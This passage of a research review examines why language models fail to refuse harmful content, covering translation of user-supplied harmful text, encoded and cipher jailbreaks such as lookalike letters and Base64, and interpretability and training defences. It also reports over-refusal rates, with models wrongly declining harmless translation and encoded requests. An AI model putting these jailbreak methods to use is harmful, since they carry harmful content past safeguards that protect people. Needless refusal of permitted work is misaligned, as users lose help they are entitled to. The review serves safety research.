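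Apart from the 2024 study, which went up to 72 billion parameters, most of the detailed results also come from small models, with 14 billion or fewer. Joad and colleagues explicitly make no claim about models of 70 billion or more, where the directions may separate further. None of these experiments examined the internals of the leading commercial models of 2026. Those models may recognise harm better in rare languages and may connect recognition to refusal differently, especially if their training, like GPT-5's, scores the safety of the reply.

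## Do models judge the task or the text?

A model can detect harm in a request and still answer it, so something besides detection must affect whether it refuses. The form of the request is a likely factor. When users ask for an operation, they supply a task, such as "translate this", and a text to apply it to. A model that judged only the text would refuse to translate a bomb-making manual but would decode a scrambled cake recipe. If it judged only the task, it would translate the manual, because translation is harmless, and might refuse to decode the recipe, because scrambled requests look like jailbreaks.

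Researchers tested both situations in 2026 by putting harmful text in plain view inside harmless tasks and by making harmless text look like an attack.

### Harmful text in plain view

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence. A model without safety training wrote the passages, and the researchers kept those marked as harmful by OpenAI's moderation classifier, a program that flags breaches of the company's usage policies. They paired every passage with each of nine tasks, for a total of 12,213 prompts per model. The same classifier judged the replies, and on a sample of 600 it agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time.

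The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over the nine models and for Qwen3 alone.

| Task | Main source of the reply | All nine models | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Chinese | The user's text | 51.2 | 95.6 |
| Summarising | The user's text | 40.0 | 74.0 |
| Polishing | The user's text | 31.9 | 41.6 |
| Explaining with examples | Both | 35.2 | 77.2 |
| Writing a story | Both | 32.5 | 39.9 |
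| Extending the text | Both | 26.8 | 43.3 |
| Suggesting how to spread it | The model's knowledge | 14.5 | 20.1 |
| Writing posts in its style | The model's knowledge | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Writing posts on its topic | The model's knowledge | 7.1 | 0.4 |

The passages were the same in every row, so the differences come from the task. But the percentages count harmful replies, not tasks that the models agreed to do. A faithful translation of a harmful passage is harmful, whereas a model can write harmless posts on the same topic. So part of the difference between translation and topic writing comes from how much of the passage each task preserves.

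The text also affected the models' replies. On average, a passage of graphic violence drew harmful replies on 4.8 of the nine tasks, and a hateful passage on only 0.9. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 6.4 and 1.4. If the models judged only the task, the figures for the two categories would be similar, unless the classifier was much better at detecting harmful replies in one than in the other. In a follow-up with six older models, four also produced harmful translations less often when harmful passages made up more of the text.

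Some newer models gave harmful replies more often than an older one. Averaged over the tasks, the rate was 35.5% for GPT-5.2 and 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Llama 3 had the lowest rate, at 4.3%. Chu and colleagues suspect a gap in the training data. They read 500 examples from a large public dataset of human preferences and found none that resembled a request to translate harmful text. A model trained on such data would have had little chance to learn how to handle these requests, though the commercial models' training data is not public.

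Models may also scrutinize harmful content less when the user supplies it than when they supply it themselves. In another follow-up, models wrote posts about a fictional character, based either on the user's text alone or on that text and their own knowledge. Posts based on the user's text alone were harmful more often, by 32 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo. Chu and colleagues conclude that models filter their own knowledge more strictly. A simpler possibility is that a model with more material to draw on includes less of the user's harmful text.

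### What happens when the user asks for a check

The models might have failed to recognise the harm, or recognised it and carried on. Chu and colleagues tested this by asking the six older models to check whether each of the 94 hateful passages broke the rules before translating it, and had people judge the replies.

With the check, five of the six models produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had translated every passage without the check, translated about 28%. The models' actions matched their verdicts more than 93% of the time, so they nearly always refused to translate a text they had called harmful. Telling the models to skip the check made little difference to five of them, which suggests that they had not been checking much before. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful translations rose by 23 percentage points.

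These models could evidently recognise hateful text but did not always use that ability. This fits the finding that in some languages a model registers harm without refusing. However, the experiment can't show whether the models had registered the harm before they were asked about it. Asking for a check makes the model consider whether the text is harmful, and also suggests that the user would accept a refusal. The researchers also did not try the check on harmless passages, so they can't rule out that the instruction made the models suspicious of everything.

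### Whether the model should refuse at all

Counting these translations as failures assumes that the model should have refused. Chu and colleagues defend this assumption by appealing to the ethics of human translators. They say the code of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires translators to turn down material that could harm the public interest. They also cite a Massachusetts man whom a US court convicted of supporting al-Qaeda, in part by translating its texts and videos.

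One objection to refusing to translate harmful text is that the user already has it. A moderator may need to know what a foreign-language post says, and someone who has received a threat may need to read it. Refusing protects nobody in these cases. A translation can still do harm by reaching people who could not read the original, but the model adds no dangerous information.

OpenAI has drawn a similar line in its Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary by the blogger thezvi, reports that the February 2025 version restricted hazardous information but allowed models to transform it when the user had supplied it. It prohibited transformations only for sexual content involving minors. If the rule still applied to GPT-5.2, some of that model's "failures" were intended behaviour. The rule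 would allow a model to transform a weapons manual supplied by the user, but not necessarily the hateful and sexual passages in the tests.

The objection is strongest for translation, summarising and polishing. It is weaker when the model extends a harmful text or explains it with examples, because the model may add something the user did not already have, so the 26.8% for extending a text is arguably more worrying than the 51.2% for translating one.

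Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, take the opposite view from Chu and colleagues. They count refusing a harmless task as an error, however harmful the text. Declining to translate a hateful passage, which improves a model's result in Chu and colleagues' study, therefore worsens it in theirs. Llama 3 looked safest in Chu and colleagues' study, but its close relative Llama-3.1-8B wrongly refused 36.7% of translations in Maskey and colleagues' study.

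Maskey and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on twelve tasks, and its refusal rate varied widely. It wrongly refused 27.7% of requests to say whether a text was positive or negative and 24.0% of requests for keywords, but only 1.6% of requests to shuffle a text's characters and 0.5% of requests to shuffle its words. Shuffling only rearranges the text, so this model refused mainly when the task depended on the text's meaning.

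The model also refused only 1.6% of requests to label each word with its part of speech. Those replies repeat every word in order, which is evidence against the explanation that the model rarely refuses to shuffle text because shuffled text looks less harmful in the reply. The translation figure comes from only 49 prompts and the shuffling figures from 186 each, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is too large for sample size alone to explain.

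### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Tests of encoded jailbreaks usually send only harmful requests and count refusals as successes, so a model that refuses every encoded request would get a perfect score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, checked eleven papers on attacks that transform the request and found only one that reported how often models refused harmless text in the same form. Wei and colleagues had tested this in 2023, but with a single harmless prompt.

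Zhang and colleagues used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, paired by theme so that a model could not tell them apart by subject. For each form of request, they computed the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones.

The main encoding replaced letters with near-identical ones from another alphabet. As in typical attack tests, a template introduced the request as encoded. The four open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, could decode 88% to 98% of the encoded harmful requests, and nearly always decoded the harmless ones about as well. The table gives refusal rates in per cent and the harm gap as a fraction.

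| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Plain, harm gap | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless | Encoded, harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92 | 10 | +0.82 | 99 | 99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92 | 11 | +0.81 | 91 | 30 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95 | 16 | +0.79 | 93 | 48 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38 | 1 | +0.37 | 91 | 63 | +0.28 |

When requests were in plain English, Llama and Qwen were almost indistinguishable. Under the encoding, Llama refused 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 99 of the 100 harmless ones, so its gap was 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. Qwen's gap fell only to 0.91 − 0.30 = 0.61. Llama would look slightly safer on a test with only harmful requests, even though its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

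Such a test would also make Mistral look far safer under attack than in ordinary use, since its refusals of harmful requests rose from 38% to 91%. But its refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%. With 100 prompts of each kind, the fall in the harm gap is statistically clear for Llama, Qwen and Tülu but not for Mistral.

One could defend Llama's behaviour as a sensible policy, since few people have an innocent reason to disguise their letters. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that because they are criticising the tests, not the models.

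### A template with nothing encoded

The encoded requests had unusual characters and a template, while the plain ones had neither. To separate the effects of the two, Zhang and colleagues sent requests in ordinary English inside the same template. The table shows the harm gaps from this separate run, which differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Plain | Template only | Encoded | Lost to the template | Lost to the characters |
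|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.83 | +0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.82 | +0.80 | +0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu-3-8B | +0.80 | +0.52 | +0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.36 | +0.48 | +0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

Most of Llama's loss came from the template. The model refused 10% of the harmless requests in plain English, but 83% when the template labeled them as encoded, even though they were still in plain English. Difficulty in decoding can't explain these refusals, because the requests needed no decoding. This is the clearest evidence that a model can judge a request by its presentation instead of its content.

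The template had little effect on Qwen, and its loss came almost entirely from the characters. For Tülu, the template mattered more, and the effect of the characters was too small to separate from chance. Mistral's result is hard to interpret because 38% of its replies to the template-only requests appeared to repeat the request, and the researchers could not tell pointless repetition from ordinary quotation.

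### A second encoding

A single encoding might be a special case, so Zhang and colleagues looked for others that the models could read and that gave trustworthy results. Of the seven they measured, only one besides the first met both conditions on more than one model. It writes the request in mathematical symbols that look like letters.

| Model | Refused, harmful (%) | Refused, harmless (%) | Harm gap |
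|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 41 | +0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86 | 9 | +0.77 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 44 | 6 | +0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 100 | Not meaningful |

The results were quite different from those for the first encoding. Qwen's gap was nearly as wide as in plain English. Tülu refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, compared with 93% in the first encoding and 95% in plain English. Llama refused fewer harmful requests than in plain English and four times as many harmless ones.

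Mistral could not read the symbols, so its refusals don't show whether it can tell harmful from harmless. The same would be true of any model given a cipher it cannot decode.

The same model can therefore refuse too often with one encoding and too rarely with another, even when it can read both. This is a problem for the simple argument that encodings work as jailbreaks only because they hide the content. If that were true, two encodings that a model reads about equally well should have roughly the same effect on refusal.

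### What further training changed

Tülu's developers published versions of the model from three stages of training, all built on the same pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues tested the versions produced by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. They used the first encoding, with the lookalike letters.

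| | Fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful refused (%) | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| Plain, harmless refused (%) | 45 | 17 | 16 |
| Plain, harm gap | +0.55 | +0.79 | +0.80 |
| Encoded, harmful refused (%) | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Encoded, harmless refused (%) | 79 | 61 | 48 |
| Encoded, harm gap | +0.20 | +0.29 | +0.46 |

Training after the first stage improved the harm gap by 0.25 in plain English and by 0.26 under the encoding. In both cases, the model mainly learned to refuse fewer harmless requests. The improvement carried over to encoded text, but the model was still much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when they were encoded. The harm gap under the encoding was 0.35 smaller than in plain English before this training and 0.34 smaller after it.

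A test with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement. Refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%. That change is too small to distinguish from chance and, if anything, would look like a slight loss of safety.

The plain-English results are just as necessary. In an earlier analysis, the researchers had only the encoded results. Refusals of harmless requests fell from stage to stage, and the researchers concluded that training was repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew the claim when they found that these refusals had fallen in plain English too.

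These findings come from four small models and mostly one encoding. The models refused nearly 100% of encoded harmful requests, so that rate had little room to rise, which alone can narrow a gap in refusal rates. The results show that refusal can stop depending on whether a request is harmful, but they don't show how often this happens in larger models.

### How scoring goes wrong

Zhang and colleagues list twelve faults in their own measurements, several of which would affect any study of encoded jailbreaks. The worst was in the language model they used to judge whether a jailbreak had succeeded. When they gave it replies to harmless requests in plain English, where there was no jailbreak to succeed, it labeled 61 to 70% of them as successes. On harmful requests, the success rate it reported was almost exactly 100% minus the refusal rate. The judge was detecting replies that were not refusals,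 so the researchers threw out all their figures for successful attacks.

The judge of refusals had a different weakness, because the researchers had told it to count repetitions and irrelevant replies as refusals. Models often respond to encoded text by repeating it. When the researchers tested the judge on 1,500 items, with the encoded text alone as the "reply", it labelled every one a refusal. Two models from other developers then labelled a sample of its verdicts. An estimated 63% of the supposed refusals were really repetitions or irrelevant replies by one model's labels, and 49% by the other's.

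"Refused" in the tables above therefore means only that the model did not engage with the request. To check whether repetitions had distorted the harm gap, the researchers recalculated it without the repetitions and discarded any result that changed too much. The lookalike letters passed on all four models, with Llama's gap changing by 0.002. Two other encodings failed on three of the four models.

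A third fault made models look worse at decoding than they were. The researchers had accepted an answer only if it matched the original text exactly or contained it word for word, so one wrong word could cause a good decoding to be counted as a failure. A more lenient rule changed 328 results across two models from "could not decode" to "decoded".

Half of the twelve faults made models look safer than they were. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because broken tests tend to show no successful attacks, and few researchers check reassuring results for errors. The judge of jailbreak success made models look less safe than they were, so studies that rely on such judges may exaggerate how well encoded attacks work.

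### Scoring comprehension and safety separately

A refusal rate is hard to interpret unless we know that the model could read the request. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models only to decode enciphered text. They compared each model's accuracy on harmless texts, harmful requests and the opening words of harmful answers. Accuracy on the harmless texts shows whether the model can use the cipher, and lower accuracy on the other two may be an effect of safety training.

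The experiment combines the two situations tested in 2026 by putting encoded harmful text inside an otherwise harmless task. The table shows the percentage of exact answers for a simple letter-shift cipher, with BLEU scores in brackets. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases the reply shares with the correct text, and a perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful requests | Openings of harmful answers |
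|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% (1.00) | 64% (0.65) | 78% (0.80) |
| GPT-4o | 90% (0.98) | 76% (0.95) | 95% (0.99) |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% (0.83) | 30% (0.75) | 51% (0.86) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% (0.19) | 2% (0.14) | 3% (0.16) |

Claude decoded almost every harmless text, so neither the cipher nor the task made it refuse. On harmful requests, its exact answers and its BLEU score both fell by about a third, as we would expect if it decoded about two-thirds of the requests and declined the rest. In this case, its refusals seem to have depended on the content of the text.

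GPT-4o's rate of exact answers was also 14 percentage points lower on harmful requests, but its BLEU score hardly changed, so most of the extra failures must have been near misses rather than refusals. Maskey and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses exact copies of harmful text more than partial ones, and mention replies with "boom" in place of "bomb". Models often make such small slips when decoding harmless text too, so the slips are weak evidence of a safety mechanism. The harmful and harmless texts also differed in length and wording, which could have affected accuracy.

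Gemini could barely decode any of the three kinds of text, so its scores were nearly the same for all of them. These similar scores don't show that it treats harmful and harmless text alike.

Maskey and colleagues also distinguish decoding a harmful request from decoding a harmful answer. They consider it overcautious to refuse the first, which only reveals what someone asked, but want the model to refuse the second, which produces the dangerous text itself. Claude did the opposite, with a larger drop on requests than on answers. Requests may look more like what safety training teaches a model to refuse. The answers were also only short openings, which may have contained little harmful content.

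### Too little refusal and too much

All these models except GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are small or old by late 2026, and the tests with harmless encoded text included neither of those two. In September 2026, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reported that encoded requests still got past refusals in some Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, though to very different degrees.

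Refusal often depends on the form of the task, although Claude's decoding and Qwen's wide harm gaps show that it doesn't have to. When it does, models refuse too little when harmful text arrives in a familiar task such as translation, and too much when harmless text arrives in a form they associate with attacks. Both errors could come from the same gap in training. If the training examples include few harmful texts to translate and few harmless encoded texts, a model can fit them by learning which kinds of request to refuse, without learning to check what the text says.

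## How harmful content can get past refusal

The argument's third premise is that an operation can carry harmful content through to the output without the model recognising the harm and refusing. A successful jailbreak shows that harmful content got through, but not why the model failed to refuse. The model may have missed the harm, recognised it only after beginning to answer, or recognised it while reading the prompt without this triggering a refusal.

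These accounts predict different internal states, and they disagree about what further training could repair.

| Account | Harm signal while reading the prompt | Harm signal while writing the reply | Would a stronger link from harm to refusal help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | Low | Low | No |
| Late recognition | Low | High | Yes, if it acts during the reply |
| Broken link | High | High | Yes, even before the reply |

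"Low" means no higher than for matched harmless requests. One jailbreak can involve several failures. For example, a model might fail to detect the harm in a prompt, then detect it in its own reply but continue writing. This would be late recognition followed by a broken link.

### Forms that safety training did not cover

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes encoded jailbreaks to mismatched generalisation, the gap between the text a model can handle and the text its safety training covered. Large models learn to read Base64 and follow instructions written in it from the huge variety of text in pretraining. Safety training uses far fewer examples, probably none of them in Base64. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes the problem as overfitting, in which the model learns to refuse requests that resemble its training examples and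 few others.

Wei and colleagues tested models on 32 harmful requests, most of them taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests in plain English, and Claude v1.3 answered none. When both the request and the reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, answered only 3% in Base64, and 91% of its replies were unclear, apparently because it could not follow the encoded text. The jailbreak worked only on models that could read the encoding. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity". They warned that larger models would acquire more such abilities, and suggested that GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13, which GPT-4 could not do reliably. GPT-5 has since encoded single words in ROT13 without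 a mistake.

Mismatched generalisation is a claim about training, and it fits equally well whether the model fails to recognise harm or recognises it without connecting it to refusal. If safety training works by connecting concepts of harm to refusal, that connection could be weak for a form of text the training never covered, even when the model understands the content. Something like this seems to happen in many low-resource languages. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could not tell which of the two was happening.

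One of their results suggests that the models had not simply missed the harm. When the request was in Base64 but the reply was in ordinary text, GPT-4 answered 9% of the requests and Claude none, although the requests were encoded just as before. Wei and colleagues infer that the opening of a reply, once the model can read it, influences whether the model refuses, which would be a case of late recognition. The sample is small, though, and they tested only one harmless prompt, which is too few to tell how far Claude was reacting to the encoding itself.

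To give useful help with an encoded request, a model has to work out what the request says, which is another, more general reason to doubt missed harm as an explanation. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) reports that probes could detect harmful content in enciphered text almost perfectly once a model could read the cipher, but not before. A probe result does not show that the model uses the information, but it is hard to argue that a cipher hides a request's content from a model that answers it. Missed harm is more plausible when the model only has to rearrange or replace symbols.

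### A word assembled from letters

Lindsey and colleagues traced a jailbreak step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same method as in their antonym experiment. The user asked how to make a bomb without writing the word "bomb", which the model had to assemble from letters. The model wrote the word, began to explain how to make one, and then stopped and refused.

When the question came in plain English, features for "bomb" and "make" combined to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for harmful requests, so the model refused from the first word. In the disguised version, no feature for "bomb" was active to start this chain. The model worked out the letters along separate paths, and each path raised the scores of outputs with the right letter in the right place. Together the paths made "bomb" the most likely output, but the model had not combined the letters into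 the idea of a bomb. It also had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong, as one would expect if it was adding up letters without representing a particular word.

The model did not refuse after writing the word "bomb", even though every later position could attend to it. The two most relevant features for harm or refusal were active at only about 30% and 10% of their strength in the plain-English case. The researchers suspected that the model had represented the subject but not the request, because its attention heads had not combined the instruction to make something, which was in the prompt, with the word "bomb" in the reply.

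The researchers tested this by activating a feature for making a bomb just after the model had written the word "bomb". The features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse at once. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of a refusal to 6% at most. The researchers had to set the bomb-making feature to ten times the strength it naturally reached later, so the test shows that this route to refusal exists, but not how easily the model uses it.

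The model then restated the request in its own words, and its bomb-making features rose to about 80% of their strength for a plain-English request. The model now represented the harm, but the chance of an immediate refusal was only about 5%. It continued the sentence to stay grammatical and consistent, then refused at the start of the next one, where features that mark a new sentence combined with those for harmful requests. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features, the model kept complying, but only if its attention was allowed to change as a result. With attention held fixed, it still refused, in different words. Much of the mechanism therefore runs through attention, which the method cannot trace.

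This is mainly a case of late recognition, with a broken link for the rest of the sentence. The jailbreak is also fragile, since replacing one word of the prompt with another that supplied the same letter made an early refusal very likely. The replacement did not change the operation or its result, so the operation alone cannot explain why the original prompt worked.

The result also does not carry over directly to ciphers. When the small open models that Gross and colleagues studied decoded a cipher, the whole English word appeared inside the model before the output. This gives a model a chance to recognise the word, which Claude 3.5 Haiku did not have here.

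### The same word, spelled out

Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a variant of the prompt that spelled the word out letter by letter. They had planned to use it as a halfway point between the plain question and the jailbreak, but the model seemed to refuse it more often than the plain question.

When the prompt spelled out the word "bomb", the model refused even a question about how to detect one, and replied as though the user wanted to build one. It answered the same harmless question when it was asked in plain English, and when the model had to assemble the word as in the original jailbreak.

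One clue is that when the word was written out in full, the circuit's features for "bomb" fed directly into those for harmful requests, and the word "make" contributed very little. As this would predict, replacing "make" with "detect" changed nothing. But recognising the word "bomb" cannot be the whole cause, because one of these features was more active on the plain harmless question, which the model answered. When the researchers looked for other causes, they mostly found "error nodes", the parts of the computation that their approximate copy of the model fails to reproduce.

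Chen and Lindsey guess that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks the model had learned to refuse, but they found no feature for disguised text that would confirm it. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. If they are right, the model made the same error as Llama-3.1-8B, which refused harmless encoded requests. Two disguises of one word had opposite effects, so disguising a request does not reliably make a refusal less likely.

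### What three kinds of jailbreak do to the harm signal

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku examines a single prompt. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: persona, rewording, and code (the request is written as a programming task). As in earlier studies, they measured the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the prompt.

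They also computed both directions for the reply, averaging the residual stream over its first 32 tokens. The harmfulness direction was the average for harmful replies minus the average for harmless ones, and the refusal direction was the average for refusals minus the average for harmful replies. Since the models normally refused, the researchers obtained the harmful replies by ablating the refusal direction.

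The table shows what they found at layer 27 of Llama, using only jailbreaks that had succeeded.

| Request | Harmfulness, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Harmfulness, reply | Refusal, reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | High | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High | High |
| Rewording | Below harmless requests | High | High | High |
| Code | Like harmless requests | Like harmless requests | Moderate | Weak |

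The persona jailbreak fits a broken link between recognizing harm and refusing, because the model represented the harm in the prompt but activation along the refusal direction stayed low. Rewording fits late recognition, since the harm signal rose only during the reply. In the prompt, that signal was lower than for harmless requests in nearly every layer, perhaps because the reworded requests resembled educational questions. The code jailbreak comes closest to missed harm. The model represented the prompt as harmless, and the harm signal rose only partially while it wrote the reply.

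A high reading on the refusal direction is evidently not enough to make a model refuse. When a request was reworded, the direction was active before the reply began, but the model answered anyway. It was active again while the model wrote harmful text. Chua and colleagues say this second activation comes too late to change the reply, but that does not explain why the earlier activation did not lead to a refusal.

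Qwen's results were less clear. Code again looked harmless in the prompt, but the persona and rewording had moderate to high readings on both directions. During the reply, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at the corresponding layer, compared with 0.27 in Llama, so a high reading on one largely implies a high reading on the other.

The finding that models register harm in their own replies also needs some caution. For each kind of request, the researchers plotted the reply at the token where the signal peaked, so the plots show recognition at its strongest. The harmless comparison replies came from ordinary chat on different subjects, so part of the signal may reflect topic. But the harmfulness directions for prompts and replies were similar in all five model families they examined, which suggests that models represent harm in much the same way when processing a prompt and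 when generating a reply.

### Training as a causal test

If models recognise harm and fail to act on it, then strengthening the link should stop jailbreaks, including ones that are absent from the training data. Chua and colleagues tried this with a method they call HARC, for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling". Let h be the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the harmfulness direction, and r the same for the refusal direction. For each harmful request, training adds a penalty of

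max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − r).

Suppose a harmful request gives h = 0.6 and r = 0.1, so the model detects the harm but has little tendency to refuse. The penalty is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training reduces it by raising r. For harmless requests, the penalty is max(0, h) + max(0, r), which pushes both values down. Similar penalties apply to the reply. The model also trains on written refusals, and another term keeps its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

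The researchers tested four kinds of jailbreak: rewording, persuasion, layered fiction and code. A language model rated how harmful the replies were, and the researchers rescaled the average rating to a range of 0 to 1. Training cut this score by a factor of about 4.7 in both models, from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen. None of the test prompts were in the training data.

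That factor overstates the effect of the coupling, because the models also had ordinary refusal training. A second experiment, without the fiction jailbreak, separated the effect of the coupling from that of the training. In the table, "Jailbreaks" is the average score for rewording, persuasion and code, and the last column for each model gives the percentage of harmless requests it refused.

| Training | Llama, jailbreaks | Llama, code only | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, jailbreaks | Qwen, code only | Qwen, harmless refused |
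|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.35 | 10.9 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 9.1 |
| Refusals only | 0.18 | 0.46 | 23.9 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 33.9 |
| Refusals, harmless answers preserved | 0.23 | 0.39 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 9.6 |
| Same, with coupling in the prompt | 0.12 | 0.27 | 3.9 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 5.7 |
| Same, with coupling in the reply | 0.11 | 0.22 | 7.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 10.4 |
| Same, with both | 0.12 | 0.29 | 3.5 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 2.6 |

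Refusal training that preserved harmless answers lowered Llama's score from 0.49 to 0.23, and full coupling lowered it to 0.12. In Qwen, coupling lowered the score from 0.40 to 0.17. Coupling itself therefore roughly halved the score. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so they had not simply become more cautious. Another method in the comparison lowered Qwen's score on the four jailbreaks to 0.019, but the model then refused every harmless request.

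This is good evidence that the models had a usable harm signal that was not producing refusals, but weaker evidence about where the signal fails. Rewording suppressed the harm signal in Llama's prompt but not in its reply, so coupling in the reply should have worked better against rewording. Instead, coupling in the prompt did slightly better in Llama (0.08 against 0.11) and much better in Qwen (0.08 against 0.21). This may be because the penalty raises h and r separately, without requiring refusal to depend on harmfulness. Training may have improved the recognition of harm as well as its link to refusal.

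The tests included harmless requests only in plain form, so the researchers could not compute the harm gap for requests written as jailbreaks. The trained models may have learned to treat programming tasks or elaborate stories in general as signs of harm. The four jailbreaks the researchers tested did not include the persona jailbreak, the clearest example of a broken link.

Code jailbreaks were the hardest to defend against. Ordinary refusal training made the models more vulnerable to them. Coupling helped, but even after training, the models' internal states on code jailbreaks still resembled those on harmless requests. Chua and colleagues say the penalty had almost no signal on such prompts. That explanation is doubtful, because the penalty is larger when the readings are lower, and the training data contained none of the code jailbreaks from the tests. A simpler explanation is that what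 the models learned from plain requests did not generalise to code, which would be another case of mismatched generalisation.

The code jailbreak also worked better on larger models. Before coupling, it scored 0.35 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.69 on the 70-billion-parameter one. In Qwen, the score rose from 0.42 on the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.63 on the 72-billion-parameter one. Better programming ability may have made the larger models easier to jailbreak in this way, as Wei and colleagues predicted.

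After finding that jailbreak prompts weaken the refusal direction, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Surface Alignment*) imitated the effect during training. They ablated the direction at random layers and tokens while still requiring the model to refuse, so it had to learn to refuse using whatever information about the harm remained. This training cut attack success rates by about 95% across four families of open models and six kinds of attack.

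That result fits a broken link, since a model could hardly rebuild a refusal if it had missed the harm. But Xie and colleagues also trained the models to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. Standard safety training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, so some of the improvement behind the 95% could come from models learning to stop partway through.

### A shared mechanism for harmful replies

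Recognising harm and producing it turn out to be partly separate abilities. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports a search for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, that a model needs for harmful replies but not for ordinary ones. For each weight W, the researchers computed

importance = W × ∂L/∂W,

where the loss L is high when the model gives a harmful reply a low probability. Setting a weight to zero changes the loss by roughly minus its importance. A weight of 0.2 with a slope of −3 has an importance of −0.6, so removing it raises the loss by about 0.6 and makes the harmful reply less likely. The researchers removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that also mattered for harmless tasks.

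Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters, sharply reduced harmful replies. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Weights found using one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. They gave fewer harmful answers, partly because they refused more often. But even when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. Further training on harmful examples restored most of the ability to produce such answers, so the underlying knowledge had survived.

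A model can lose the ability to produce harmful replies and still recognise harm, so recognition does not depend on the mechanism that writes the reply. This helps explain how a model can recognise harm and still write a harmful answer when the link between recognition and refusal is broken.

The study includes a Base64 test, which is more directly relevant to encodings. Llama-3.1-8B could not read Base64, so the results cover only two Qwen2.5 models. The table gives average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

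| Model | Plain English | Plain English, pruned | Base64 | Base64, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 | 0.011 | 0.139 | 0.016 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 | 0.013 | 0.112 | 0.027 |

Pruning reduced the Base64 scores by about 88% and 76%, but the jailbreak was weak to begin with. For the larger model, the difference between Base64 and plain English was smaller than the variation between runs. The harmful content came from about a fifth of the replies.

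Pruning also reduced harmful replies to translated requests in all nine languages tested. In Llama, the score for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese fell from 0.107 to 0.007. The researchers chose the weights to prune without using encoded or translated prompts, so different ways of getting past refusal seem to lead to the same mechanism for writing harmful answers.

The Base64 result is less certain than the translation result because the pruned models may have refused more of the encoded requests or lost some of their ability to decode them, and the test cannot separate these effects from a loss of harmful output. Another useful test would be whether a pruned model can still copy or encode a harmful passage that the user supplies. If it can, those operations bypass the mechanism for composing harmful answers, as expected of operations that ignore content.

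### Which account fits which operation

The third premise holds, but no single account covers every operation.

| What the model has to do | Best-supported account | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a request in a low-resource language | Broken link, or missed harm in languages with the least data | Measurements and interventions in several open models |
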